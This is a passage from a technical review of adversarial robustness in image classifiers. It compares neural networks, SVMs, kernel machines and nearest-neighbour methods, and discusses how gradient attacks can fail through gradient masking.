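This looks like the nearest-neighbour rule, but it uses the distance to every possible member of a class, not just to the stored ones. The sideways-shifted 7 that the nearest-neighbour rule labelled a 1 is itself a possible 7, so its distance to the class of 7s is zero and it gets the right label. Nobody can compute these distances for real images, because that would require knowing every possible 7. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no way to learn it.

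To see whether real images meet the assumption, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, the restricted version of ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
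| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The distances in all four datasets are more than twice the budget, as the theorem requires. The margin is smallest for SVHN, where the distance is 0.094 and must exceed 0.062. These figures exclude a few bad examples, such as three photographs in restricted ImageNet that appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog.

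However, separation within a finite sample is a weak condition, especially in the ℓ∞ norm, where a large difference in one pixel is enough to separate two images. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was still 0.125, four times the budget. A robust classifier therefore exists for that training set, but it could not generalise because the labels are random.

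A sample from the 900-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test, because two examples of opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, far above twice the budget of 0.2. Yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that model because the full distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the model is not r-separated, but distances between sampled images cannot show that the full distribution of photographs is r-separated. They acknowledge that they measured only samples, and argue that very close pairs must be rare if the test sets contain none.

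They also checked that standard networks can represent a robust classifier by training them on the test images. Robust accuracy on those images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Because the networks were trained on the same images, this shows only that they can fit those images robustly.

### Smoothness and generalisation in trained networks

The function in the proof changes slowly near the data, so Yang and colleagues measured how fast the outputs of trained networks change. For each test image they searched within the budget for the change that altered the outputs most relative to its size. The average over images estimates a local Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, they found:

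| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on training images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 81% | 21% | 25% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 84% | 44% | 93% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84% | 49% | 91% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 85% | 52% | 79% | 8 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises how much a permitted change to the input can alter the network's outputs. Dropout switches off random units during training.

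Smoother networks were generally more robust, but smoothness alone does not explain the results. The gradient penalty made a network nearly as smooth as adversarial training did, but gave it only half the robust accuracy. The larger problem is generalisation, since the adversarially trained network classified 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images.

Dropout narrowed this gap. On SVHN, adding it to a version of TRADES raised robust accuracy from 54% to 62% and clean accuracy from 92% to 94%, close to an ordinary network's 97%. Since both rose, the earlier network cannot have reached the limit of what the data allow. But dropout did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy stayed at about 43%. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack usually lowered them by 1 to 5 points.

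Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off. One would also expect their results if robustness needs more examples than these datasets contain, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that it does need more examples for some distributions. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a dataset with a known best classifier and an unlimited supply of training images.

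### Images with a known best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built 15 such datasets. Twelve contain faces and come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". The other three contain pairs of MNIST digits. They made each dataset in four steps:

1. Split the real images into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling.
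2. Fit a separate statistical model to each class. The model, a mixture of factor analysers, describes the class as a collection of flat, low-dimensional sheets in pixel space with a little noise around each. An image on a sheet is μ + Az, where μ is a typical image, the columns of A are directions in which images vary, and z is random. The sheets have 10 dimensions for faces and 6 for digits.
3. Draw new images from the two models to serve as training and test sets.
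4. For any image, compute its probability density under each model and choose the class with the higher one. No classifier can be more accurate than this one, which is called Bayes-optimal.

Whether the optimal classifier is robust depends on the noise around the sheets. In the symmetric datasets, the noise around every sheet has the same small standard deviation, 0.01. As the noise shrinks, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest sheet. If sheets of different classes lie at least d apart, the triangle inequality then implies that almost every image is safe from ℓ2 changes smaller than d/2, as it does for templates. Richardson and Weiss proved this for sheets whose images vary by the same amounts, which their datasets only approximate. In the male/female dataset, images lay 6.2 on average from the nearest sheet of the other class, and fooling the optimal classifier took an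 average change of about 3, which fits the theorem well.

The optimal classifier becomes fragile if one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose both classes have mean 0 in one direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The two densities are equal about 0.03 from the mean, so a change of only about 0.03 makes a typical image of the first class look more like the second. If the classifier has only this direction to use, the optimal rule correctly labels 99.8% of the first class and 97.6% of the second. Its fragility comes from the data, because no other rule is more accurate. If the smaller standard deviation falls to 0.001, the boundary is only 0.004 from the mean.

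Richardson and Weiss made asymmetric versions of their datasets by adding one broad cloud of noisy images to each class. The average change needed to fool the optimal classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for 0s and 6s. None of their theorems depends on the number of pixels, so a large number of pixels is not enough to make the optimal classifier fragile.

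### What trained classifiers found on the symmetric images

Richardson and Weiss then trained a convolutional network, an RBF-SVM and a linear SVM on the symmetric datasets. They attacked each classifier with no limit on the size of the change to an image, and recorded the average ℓ2 length of the successful changes. For faces, changes with an average length below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of around 3 clearly altered the picture.

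| Task | Optimal classifier | RBF-SVM | Convolutional network | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 2.23 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 2.39 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 2.36 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 2.69 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.22 | 1.02 |

The network had a clean accuracy of at least 98% on all 15 tasks, but it was always more fragile than the optimal classifier. Making it wider or deeper did not help, nor did training it on up to a million images, freshly generated during training. This is good evidence that the fragility was not simply due to a shortage of data, at least for these images. The RBF-SVM became much more robust when trained on the same data.

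The linear SVM was the most fragile classifier, although it was also trained for a wide margin and labelled every clean test image correctly. The optimal boundary is curved, and even the best flat boundary passes much closer to the images. Training for a wide margin therefore helps only if the classifier can represent a boundary of roughly the right shape.

For the RBF-SVM, that depends on the bandwidth σ. As Bengio and colleagues showed, the boundary becomes almost flat when σ is much larger than the distances between images. The reason is that the kernel is then approximately

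K(x, xᵢ) ≈ 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²

The weights of an SVM add up to zero, so the ‖x‖² terms cancel in the sum over the examples, leaving only terms linear in x. Consistent with this, Richardson and Weiss found that an RBF-SVM with too large a bandwidth performed much like the linear SVM. They used the smallest bandwidth that still gave high accuracy. A classifier that compares inputs with the same stored examples can thus be fairly robust or very fragile, depending on the bandwidth alone.

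The choice of bandwidth probably reduced the RBF-SVM's accuracy. It averaged 95% on the face tasks and got only 86% on brown hair, while the linear SVM scored 100% on all of them. The RBF-SVM therefore came close to the optimal classifier but did not match its accuracy or robustness. It still did better than networks trained with TRADES. Only one setting of the TRADES penalty produced a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than the RBF-SVM.

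The attack on the RBF-SVM also has a weakness. On the eyeglasses task, the SVM labelled every clean image correctly and still labelled 22% correctly after the attack. An attack with no size limit should bring that to zero, as it did for the other classifiers. The attack may have failed on some images because the Gaussian kernel's gradients vanish. The averages in the table leave out these failures, and where the attack succeeded, it may have found a larger change than necessary. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the tests with a stronger attack and got similar results, but that attack also relies on gradients.

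### Blurry images and real photographs

One objection is that the synthetic images are too easy. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, and the images are somewhat blurred. Blurring removes fine detail, which may contain many of the fragile features of real photographs.

Richardson and Weiss reply that the synthetic images are close to the real ones. Networks trained on the synthetic faces were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate on real faces than networks trained on real faces. Richardson and Weiss also repeated the comparison on real images, using five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Fooling the RBF-SVM again required larger changes than fooling the network or the linear SVM.

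On real images, however, the more robust classifier was also less accurate. The RBF-SVM scored 84% on smiling and the network 88%, and on the CIFAR-10 pairs the SVM was 7% less accurate on average. Richardson and Weiss barely tuned the SVM, so its accuracy might improve. They also accept that real images may contain asymmetries that force classifiers to compromise. These results are therefore compatible with a trade-off in the data. The synthetic datasets are stronger evidence, because they show that ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when the data do not require it.

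Both causes may apply to photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that adversarially trained models lost their robustness once the permitted change was large enough to alter predictive features, but still resisted attacks that don't use non-robust features.

Richardson and Weiss hope that better regularisation, meaning explicit limits on how a network fits its data, will make deep networks robust while keeping their other strengths. They do not recommend going back to RBF-SVMs.

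### Why gradient descent may miss the robust solution

Many different networks fit the same training set, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, a tendency called its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that for two-layer networks this bias can favour solutions that are vulnerable to attacks on the training examples, even when robust solutions exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that for data that form clusters, training leads to a network that generalises well to new inputs but is not robust, although robust networks exist. Both papers analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

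Even when the bias favours the robust solution, reaching it can take too long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two units and only two training examples, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. Late in training, the network's boundary lies at

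(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two units and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The numerator settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, almost never zero. The denominator keeps growing, but only in proportion to ln t after t steps, because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident about the examples. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore falls in proportion to 1/ln t. To halve the distance, training has to square the number of steps, so what takes a thousand steps becomes a million, and the next halving takes a trillion.

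An SVM does not have this problem because its training solves for the widest margin directly. This may explain part of the difference Richardson and Weiss found. They also mention that networks may take exponentially long to reach a wide margin. But a pair of units is very different from a convolutional network. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain the same slow pair, but they have not proved it. They also cite a result in which a different kind of unit leads gradient flow to a robust network on clustered data, so the bias also depends on the network's design.

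### Nearest neighbours and kernels with unlimited data

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) examined whether similarity-based classifiers find the robust solution given enough data. It considered classifiers that take a weighted vote among the training examples, with weights that do not depend on the labels. These include nearest neighbours and a kernel vote in which each example's weight is proportional to its similarity to the input, but not SVMs, which use the labels to set their weights.

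For r-separated data, the robust accuracy of nearest neighbours provably approaches 100% for any perturbation budget below r as the training set grows. This holds with a single neighbour, and also with a growing number of neighbours if their share of the training set shrinks to zero. The same is true of kernel classifiers whose weights fall quickly enough with distance.

To see why the speed matters, let r be 1 and suppose an attacker moves an input by 0.5. If the training data is dense, some examples of the input's own class are about 0.5 away, while every example of the other class is at least 1.5 away. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.25 gives an example at 0.5 about 9 million times the weight of one at 1.5. If the weight were instead inversely proportional to the square of the distance, the ratio would be only 9 whatever the bandwidth, and many distant examples could outweigh the near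 ones.

Some local methods remain vulnerable to attack however much data they get. A histogram classifier divides the input space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe a case on a line where the positive class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the negative class the interval from 0.5 to 1. The cell between them never contains an example, so it gets a default label, in this case negative. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can then push any positive input above 0.15 into that cell. With more data, the classifier's clean accuracy approaches 100%, but its robust accuracy stays at 80%. The attack fails against the nearest-neighbour rule, which divides the empty interval in the middle. For local methods, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri blame adversarial examples mostly on the training algorithm.

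Where classes are not separated, the first step is to remove as few training examples as possible so that opposite classes lie at least 2r apart. Nearest neighbours and fast-fading kernels then approach the highest robust accuracy any classifier can have on that distribution, which may be well below 100%.

A large fixed radius reduces accuracy where classes are close together, while a small one provides less robustness than is possible where they are far apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, therefore chose a different target. Their ideal classifier gives the most probable label wherever data can occur, and elsewhere it uses the label of the nearest point where data can occur. It is as accurate as any classifier can be, and it tolerates larger changes to the input where the classes are further apart.

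They proved that nearest neighbours approach this ideal if the number of neighbours grows faster than log n but more slowly than n, where n is the number of training examples. If the number grows no faster than log n, the method fails on some distributions. Growth faster than log n is a much weaker requirement than the √(dn log n) neighbours that Wang and colleagues had proved sufficient, though the two results define robustness differently. Kernel votes also approach the ideal if the kernel decays fast enough and the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough.

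A small test on artificial data agreed with the theory. With 20% of labels flipped, no classifier could exceed 80% accuracy, and the robust accuracy of a fast-fading kernel rose towards that limit. A slow-fading kernel did well on clean inputs but not under attack. Each result is an average of only three trials of 20 test points, so the figures are rough.

### Whether a robust classifier is within reach

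The large-sample theorems do not establish how many examples are enough, and for nearest neighbours the number can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) raise the related objection to Yang and colleagues that a robust classifier may exist for separated data but be too complicated for any network of practical size to represent.

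They first proved that fitting the training set is manageable. If the classes are separated, a network with roughly Nd parameters can classify N training examples of dimension d correctly under small attacks. Robust accuracy on new inputs can be far harder, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. They proved this with a grid:

1. Place points on a regular grid in all coordinates but the last, and give each grid position an arbitrary label.
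2. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for positive points and slightly below ½ for negative ones. A classifier that reads only this coordinate is always right on clean inputs.
3. Let the attacker set the last coordinate to exactly ½. The label now depends only on the grid position, so a robust classifier has to know the label of every position.

If neighbouring positions are 0.2 apart, each coordinate between 0 and 1 has room for five. With 20 coordinates besides the last, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, positions. Li and colleagues proved that a network must grow exponentially with the input dimension d to classify a high share of them correctly for every possible labelling. The result also covers many other kinds of model. If the data lie on a surface of k dimensions, the required size grows exponentially with k instead, so it is much smaller when k is small. They cite an estimate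 that k is about 10 for MNIST.

They conjecture from this that real networks have low robust accuracy because their expressive power is limited, not because the algorithms are poor. But the theorem describes the worst case, in which neighbouring grid positions have unrelated labels and no method could generalise from some positions to others. Richardson and Weiss's symmetric datasets are much easier. A known formula gives a robust classifier for them, and an ordinary SVM gets fairly close to it with a practical number of examples. Neither result establishes whether natural photographs are more like the grid or the synthetic faces.

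## Do kernel classifiers withstand strong attacks?

Some experiments found classifiers with Gaussian kernels about as fragile as neural networks, while others found them far more robust. Nearly all of these classifiers compare raw inputs rather than learned features. The results vary with task difficulty and the attacker's budget, and some of the apparent robustness may be due only to the attack failing to find a nearby decision boundary.

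### Early attacks on SVMs

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade SVMs and small neural networks. One target was a detector of malicious PDF files, whose score is positive for files that it labels malicious. The attacker alters a malicious file step by step to lower the score, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. For a Gaussian kernel, the gradient of the similarity to a stored example xᵢ is

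∇K(x, xᵢ) = K(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)/σ²

The gradient of the SVM's score is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by its example's weight. Following the gradient to lower the score therefore moves the input away from stored malicious files and towards stored legitimate ones. Distant examples hardly affect the direction, because the factor K(x, xᵢ) is small for them.

Biggio and colleagues concluded that an attacker could easily evade such detectors. They also warned that the attack may end in an empty region far from all the examples, where the score is flat and may still be positive. To avoid this, they added a term to the attack's objective that rewards closeness to known legitimate files. This requires larger changes to the file but makes it more likely to get past the detector.

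*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that attacks built against a surrogate model trained on similar data also reliably evade SVMs.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often adversarial MNIST digits built to fool one type of classifier also fool another. An SVM with a linear kernel mislabelled 91.43% of the digits built to fool logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence about SVMs with Gaussian kernels.

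The same test confirms that transferred attacks can overstate robustness. The deep network was the most resistant classifier, mislabelling at most 38.3% of the adversarial digits built against any one model. But in a related experiment with a slightly larger attack budget, deep networks mislabelled almost every digit built against them.

### An easy task and a harder one

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained SVMs with Gaussian kernels to separate 4s from 5s in MNIST, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. After scaling every image to an ℓ2 length of 1, they searched for the smallest change to each training image that would flip its predicted label.

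| SVM | Test error, digits | Average change needed, digits | Test error, photographs | Average change needed, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Cubic polynomial kernel | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The narrow Gaussian kernel was the most accurate and the most robust on the digits. It was still the best of the four on the photographs, but a change with only 6% of the image's norm fooled it.

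Photographs of different classes lie closer together than digits of different classes, but that explains only part of the drop. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. At a stored image, the nearest-neighbour rule is safe against any change smaller than half that distance, which averages 0.36 for the digits and about 0.20 for the photographs. The narrow SVM withstood changes of nearly this size on the digits, but less than a third of this size on the photographs. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour rule, because it has stored these images and would do worse on new ones.

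Fawzi and colleagues argue that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for their task. In one of their examples, each 2-by-2 image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by brightness, so a change of length 0.1 flips its prediction. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so fooling it takes a change of length about 0.71.

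This explanation fits the digits better than the photographs. The narrow Gaussian SVM was flexible enough to label every training photograph correctly, but it was still fragile.

The search for small changes follows gradients, so it may have missed even smaller changes. Vanishing gradients are unlikely to have made it miss them, because the narrow kernel still gives a similarity of about 0.07 at a distance of 0.72.

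### A broader comparison

In the MIT master's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Wang also found theoretical evidence that clean and robust accuracy usually conflict, and concluded that designers who want a robust classifier must either choose a suitable family of models or train explicitly for robust accuracy.

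Yadav and colleagues say Wang's experiments tested SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels. In their own preprint, they conclude the opposite, that Laplace kernels and well-tuned Gaussian kernels are robust. Most of their evidence comes from three datasets in the MNIST format, which has 28-by-28 greyscale images in ten classes. FashionMNIST contains clothing, KMNIST cursive Japanese characters, and QMNIST handwritten digits.

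They trained each kernel with three loss functions:

- Square loss, used in ridge regression, pushes the score of the correct class towards 1 and the other scores towards 0.
- Hinge loss, used in SVMs, stops penalising an example once its score meets the margin.
- Logistic loss converts scores into probabilities and always rewards a higher probability for the correct class.

The networks trained for comparison were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and a much larger one called WideResNet. For each type of classifier with adjustable settings, the version with the highest clean accuracy on held-out images was chosen. This rule is sensible because it doesn't favour a setting merely for making the attack fail.

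They ran two gradient attacks, one with 100 steps of fixed size and one with adaptive steps, and reported the lower accuracy. The adaptive attack was the only one they used from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

On KMNIST, the fixed-step attack left the following accuracies:

| ℓ∞ budget | Laplace ridge regression | Gaussian SVM | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
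| 8/255 | 86.7% | 83.0% | 87.3% | 95.0% |
| 20/255 | 69.5% | 49.5% | 57.6% | 30.7% |
| 40/255 | 13.5% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, a common budget for photographs, both networks beat both kernel machines, even though neither network had been trained for robustness. The Laplace machine led only at the larger budgets. The Gaussian SVM, the type Wang tested, did no better than LeNet at any budget in the table.

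The kernels' advantage is clearer on FashionMNIST. At 8/255, the Laplace machine kept 66.3% and the Gaussian SVM 50.7%, compared with 26.9% for LeNet and 0.02% for WideResNet. Kernel machines were therefore more robust than ordinary networks in these experiments, but the size of the advantage depends on the dataset and the perturbation budget.

### The 73.4% result and the choice of loss

The most striking result in the preprint is for Gaussian kernel logistic regression. On KMNIST it kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel by 16% of its range. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. No other combination of kernel and loss did nearly as well:

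| Loss | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 73.4% | 12.5% |
| Hinge (SVM) | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Square (ridge regression) | 12.5% | 13.5% |

Replacing square loss with logistic loss added about 61 percentage points with the Gaussian kernel, and replacing the Laplace kernel with the Gaussian one added the same amount with logistic loss. The loss mattered as much as the kernel, so the Gaussian kernel alone does not explain the result. The figures warrant some caution because Yadav and colleagues give 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM in their text but 3.9% in the table that compares attacks.

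One possible explanation is that the logistic machine remains close to a simple vote among the training examples. If its weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent gives every example of a class the same weight, so the machine predicts the class whose examples have the greatest total similarity to the input. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that such a vote becomes robust with enough well-separated data, provided the kernel decays quickly with distance. The Gaussian kernel decays faster than the Laplace kernel.

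Further training corrects mistakes by making the weights less equal, so a machine that stopped early would have lower clean accuracy. Yadav and colleagues do report that logistic machines are less accurate than almost all the others on clean images. But they did not test this explanation, and an attack that fails on this machine would produce the same figures.

The comparison with LeNet is uneven, because LeNet was adversarially trained on KMNIST with a budget of 16/255 but tested with changes of up to 40/255. Adversarial training isn't designed to protect against changes larger than its budget, so a network trained for 40/255 might score much higher than 28%. The kernel machine had no adversarial training, so its result would still be impressive if it held up under stronger attacks.

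The winner, Gaussian kernel logistic regression, was less accurate than the deep networks on clean images. On FashionMNIST, it labelled 87.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for WideResNet. Yadav and colleagues describe a similar pattern on KMNIST.

To separate robustness from clean accuracy, the researchers estimated the smallest change that would fool each classifier on a few hundred test images. On KMNIST, the median change needed to fool Gaussian kernel logistic regression was nearly twice as large as that needed to fool the adversarially trained networks. On FashionMNIST, they tested only images that every classifier had labelled correctly. These estimates rely on the same gradient attack, so they share its weaknesses.

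Yadav and colleagues also devised a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. Finding the worst change to each example exactly is difficult, so they used the bound for a linear score, which is ε times the sum of its absolute slopes. For two classes, they therefore minimised

Σ ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where ℓᵢ is the logistic loss on example i, ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the norm. The penalty on slopes resembles the one that helped both kernel machines and networks in Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments. A version for many classes was the most robust classifier in the image-by-image tests, with 88.4% clean accuracy on KMNIST.

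### House numbers, photographs and tables

Kernel machines have a smaller advantage on harder images. Yadav and colleagues compared classifiers on five randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines against ℓ2 attacks and more robust against ℓ∞ attacks. These results agree with what Fawzi and colleagues found for aeroplanes and cars, and they give no reason to expect a kernel machine to be robust on all ten classes.

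On SVHN, the photographed house numbers, they compared a Gaussian kernel machine with a Recursive Feature Machine that used the same bandwidth of 0.05:

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary Gaussian kernel | Gaussian Recursive Feature Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 40/255 | 15.8% | 2.3% |

Learning features raised clean accuracy by 20 points, but the ordinary kernel was more robust to perturbations of 4/255 or larger. With Laplace kernels, robust accuracy also fell as the machine did more rounds of feature learning. This supports the concern that a learned matrix M makes some directions of the input easier to attack by stretching them.

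However, M also changes the scale of all distances, so the two machines in the table may have very different effective bandwidths. Part of the robustness could have been lost because the gradients became easier for the attack to follow.

Neither machine comes close to a good network on SVHN. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues had trained a network with 94% clean accuracy and 62% robust accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. The two papers use different attacks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points in robust accuracy and more than 30 in clean accuracy.

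Tables of data gave mixed results. Yadav and colleagues used an attack that changes only what a valid record allows. With its smallest budget and after enforcing all the constraints, it left these accuracies:

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive Feature Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Bank marketing | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
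| Adult (census incomes) | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |

Each of the three classifiers performed best once. The percentages cover only the records that satisfied the constraints, which may not be the same records for each classifier, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

### Why narrower kernels look more robust

In experiments, narrower kernels have usually looked more robust. Yadav and colleagues found this for the Laplace kernel at large budgets, but the pattern for the Gaussian kernel was weaker and varied between datasets. The guarantee for kernel machines, however, seems to favour wide kernels, because it grows with the bandwidth σ if the norm ‖f‖ stays fixed.

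Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found a much sharper effect for Gaussian SVMs. They counted how often a gradient attack could turn an MNIST 3 into a 4 within 30 steps:

| Bandwidth σ | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
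| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

There is reason to expect a narrower kernel to bring some real robustness. A very wide kernel gives an almost flat boundary, which made the RBF-SVM fragile on Richardson and Weiss's synthetic images. Narrowing the kernel lets the boundary bend towards the middle of the gap between the classes. This is consistent with the guarantee, because refitting the SVM with a different σ also changes ‖f‖.

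But narrowing the kernel can also reduce robustness. Fawzi and colleagues noticed that Gaussian SVMs often assign one class only small regions around its examples and the rest of the space to the other class. If an isolated example has weight 1.1 and the constant b is −0.1, the score falls to zero at a distance of 2.2σ from the example. That distance is 4.4 when σ is 2 but only 1.1 when σ is 0.5. With the narrower kernel, an attacker can change the label by moving the input a short way in almost any direction.

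Neither effect requires an attack to fail. Han and Rubinstein's results suggest that failure was nevertheless the main cause in their experiments.

### How a narrow kernel can hide a nearby boundary

Changing the bandwidth can change an attack's success without changing the classifier's labels, as a small example shows. An input lies at the origin of a plane, with a stored example of its own class at (−1, 0) and one of a rival class at (0, 3). Each stored example has a Gaussian unit of the same height and bandwidth σ, and the stronger response decides the label. The boundary is the line halfway between the two examples, whatever the value of σ. It lies 1.26 from the input, so true robustness does not depend on σ.

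A gradient attack on the difference between the two responses moves the input away from its own example and towards the rival example. In Biggio and colleagues' formula, the strength of each effect is the input's distance from that example times its similarity to it, divided by σ².

| Bandwidth σ | Push away from own example | Pull towards rival | Distance travelled before the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
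| 3 | 0.105 | 0.202 | about 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.0000002 | about 3.7 |

With the wide kernel, the attack takes nearly the shortest route. With the narrow one, it moves the input almost straight away from the input's own example, regardless of where the rival example is. If the attack can move the input by at most 2, it succeeds against the wide-kernel classifier but fails against the narrow-kernel one, even though the two classifiers' labels match on every input.

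An attack can rescale its steps, so the gradient's total size is not the problem. The usual ℓ∞ attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's slope, so it can use even very small slopes. But when a nearby example of the input's own class and a distant example of another class pull a pixel in opposite directions, the nearby one determines the sign. If the similarities round to zero, the slope is also zero and has no sign.

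Han and Rubinstein found a pattern that fits this mechanism when they measured the share of support vectors that had one of the opposite class within about 2.8σ. For the 3s and 4s, this share fell from 100% to 0.3% as σ decreased from 4.5 to 2, and the attack's success rate fell too. When few support vectors of opposite classes lie within reach of each other's kernels, the attacker can learn little from the gradient about where the opposite class is.

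They then designed an attack that avoids the problem by lowering the ratio of the current class's score to the runner-up's, rather than the current class's score alone. The gradient of a ratio of positive scores has the same direction as the gradient of the difference between their logarithms. The logarithm of a Gaussian is −d²/2σ², where d is the distance, so the factor that made the runner-up's contribution to the gradient vanish is gone. In the two-example problem, this attack moves straight towards the boundary and flips the label after a distance of 1.26, whatever the bandwidth.

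On ten-class MNIST, with σ = 1, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. It also succeeded every time at bandwidths from about 0.2 to 7. Its pixel changes totalled 17.8 on average, slightly less than the 19.3 that the same attack needed against a linear SVM. The narrow kernel's apparent robustness in this experiment therefore came from the failure of the original attack.

The ratio attack also has limits. On the postal digits, it raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the runner-up's score was always negative, and in that case lowering the ratio does not bring the two scores together. The remaining 28.8% of digits may be robust, or a different attack may succeed on them. Against an RBF network with 600 units, the ordinary gradient attack succeeded 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than the ratio attack.

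Han and Rubinstein describe a narrower kernel as a defence against gradient descent, and say they do not claim that it makes a classifier robust. Yadav and colleagues cite their paper for the broader finding that reduced smoothness "substantially increases robustness", and their own tests of bandwidth used only a gradient attack.

### What the query-only checks can detect

In their main experiments, Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that only queries the model. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the losses after small random changes to the image in opposite directions. It averages 16 such comparisons per step, or 32 for logistic regression.

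This revealed severe masking in one type of classifier. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by replacing the similarities to stored examples with a fixed set of random functions. The version for the Laplace kernel seemed very robust on KMNIST until SPSA attacked it:

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
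| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

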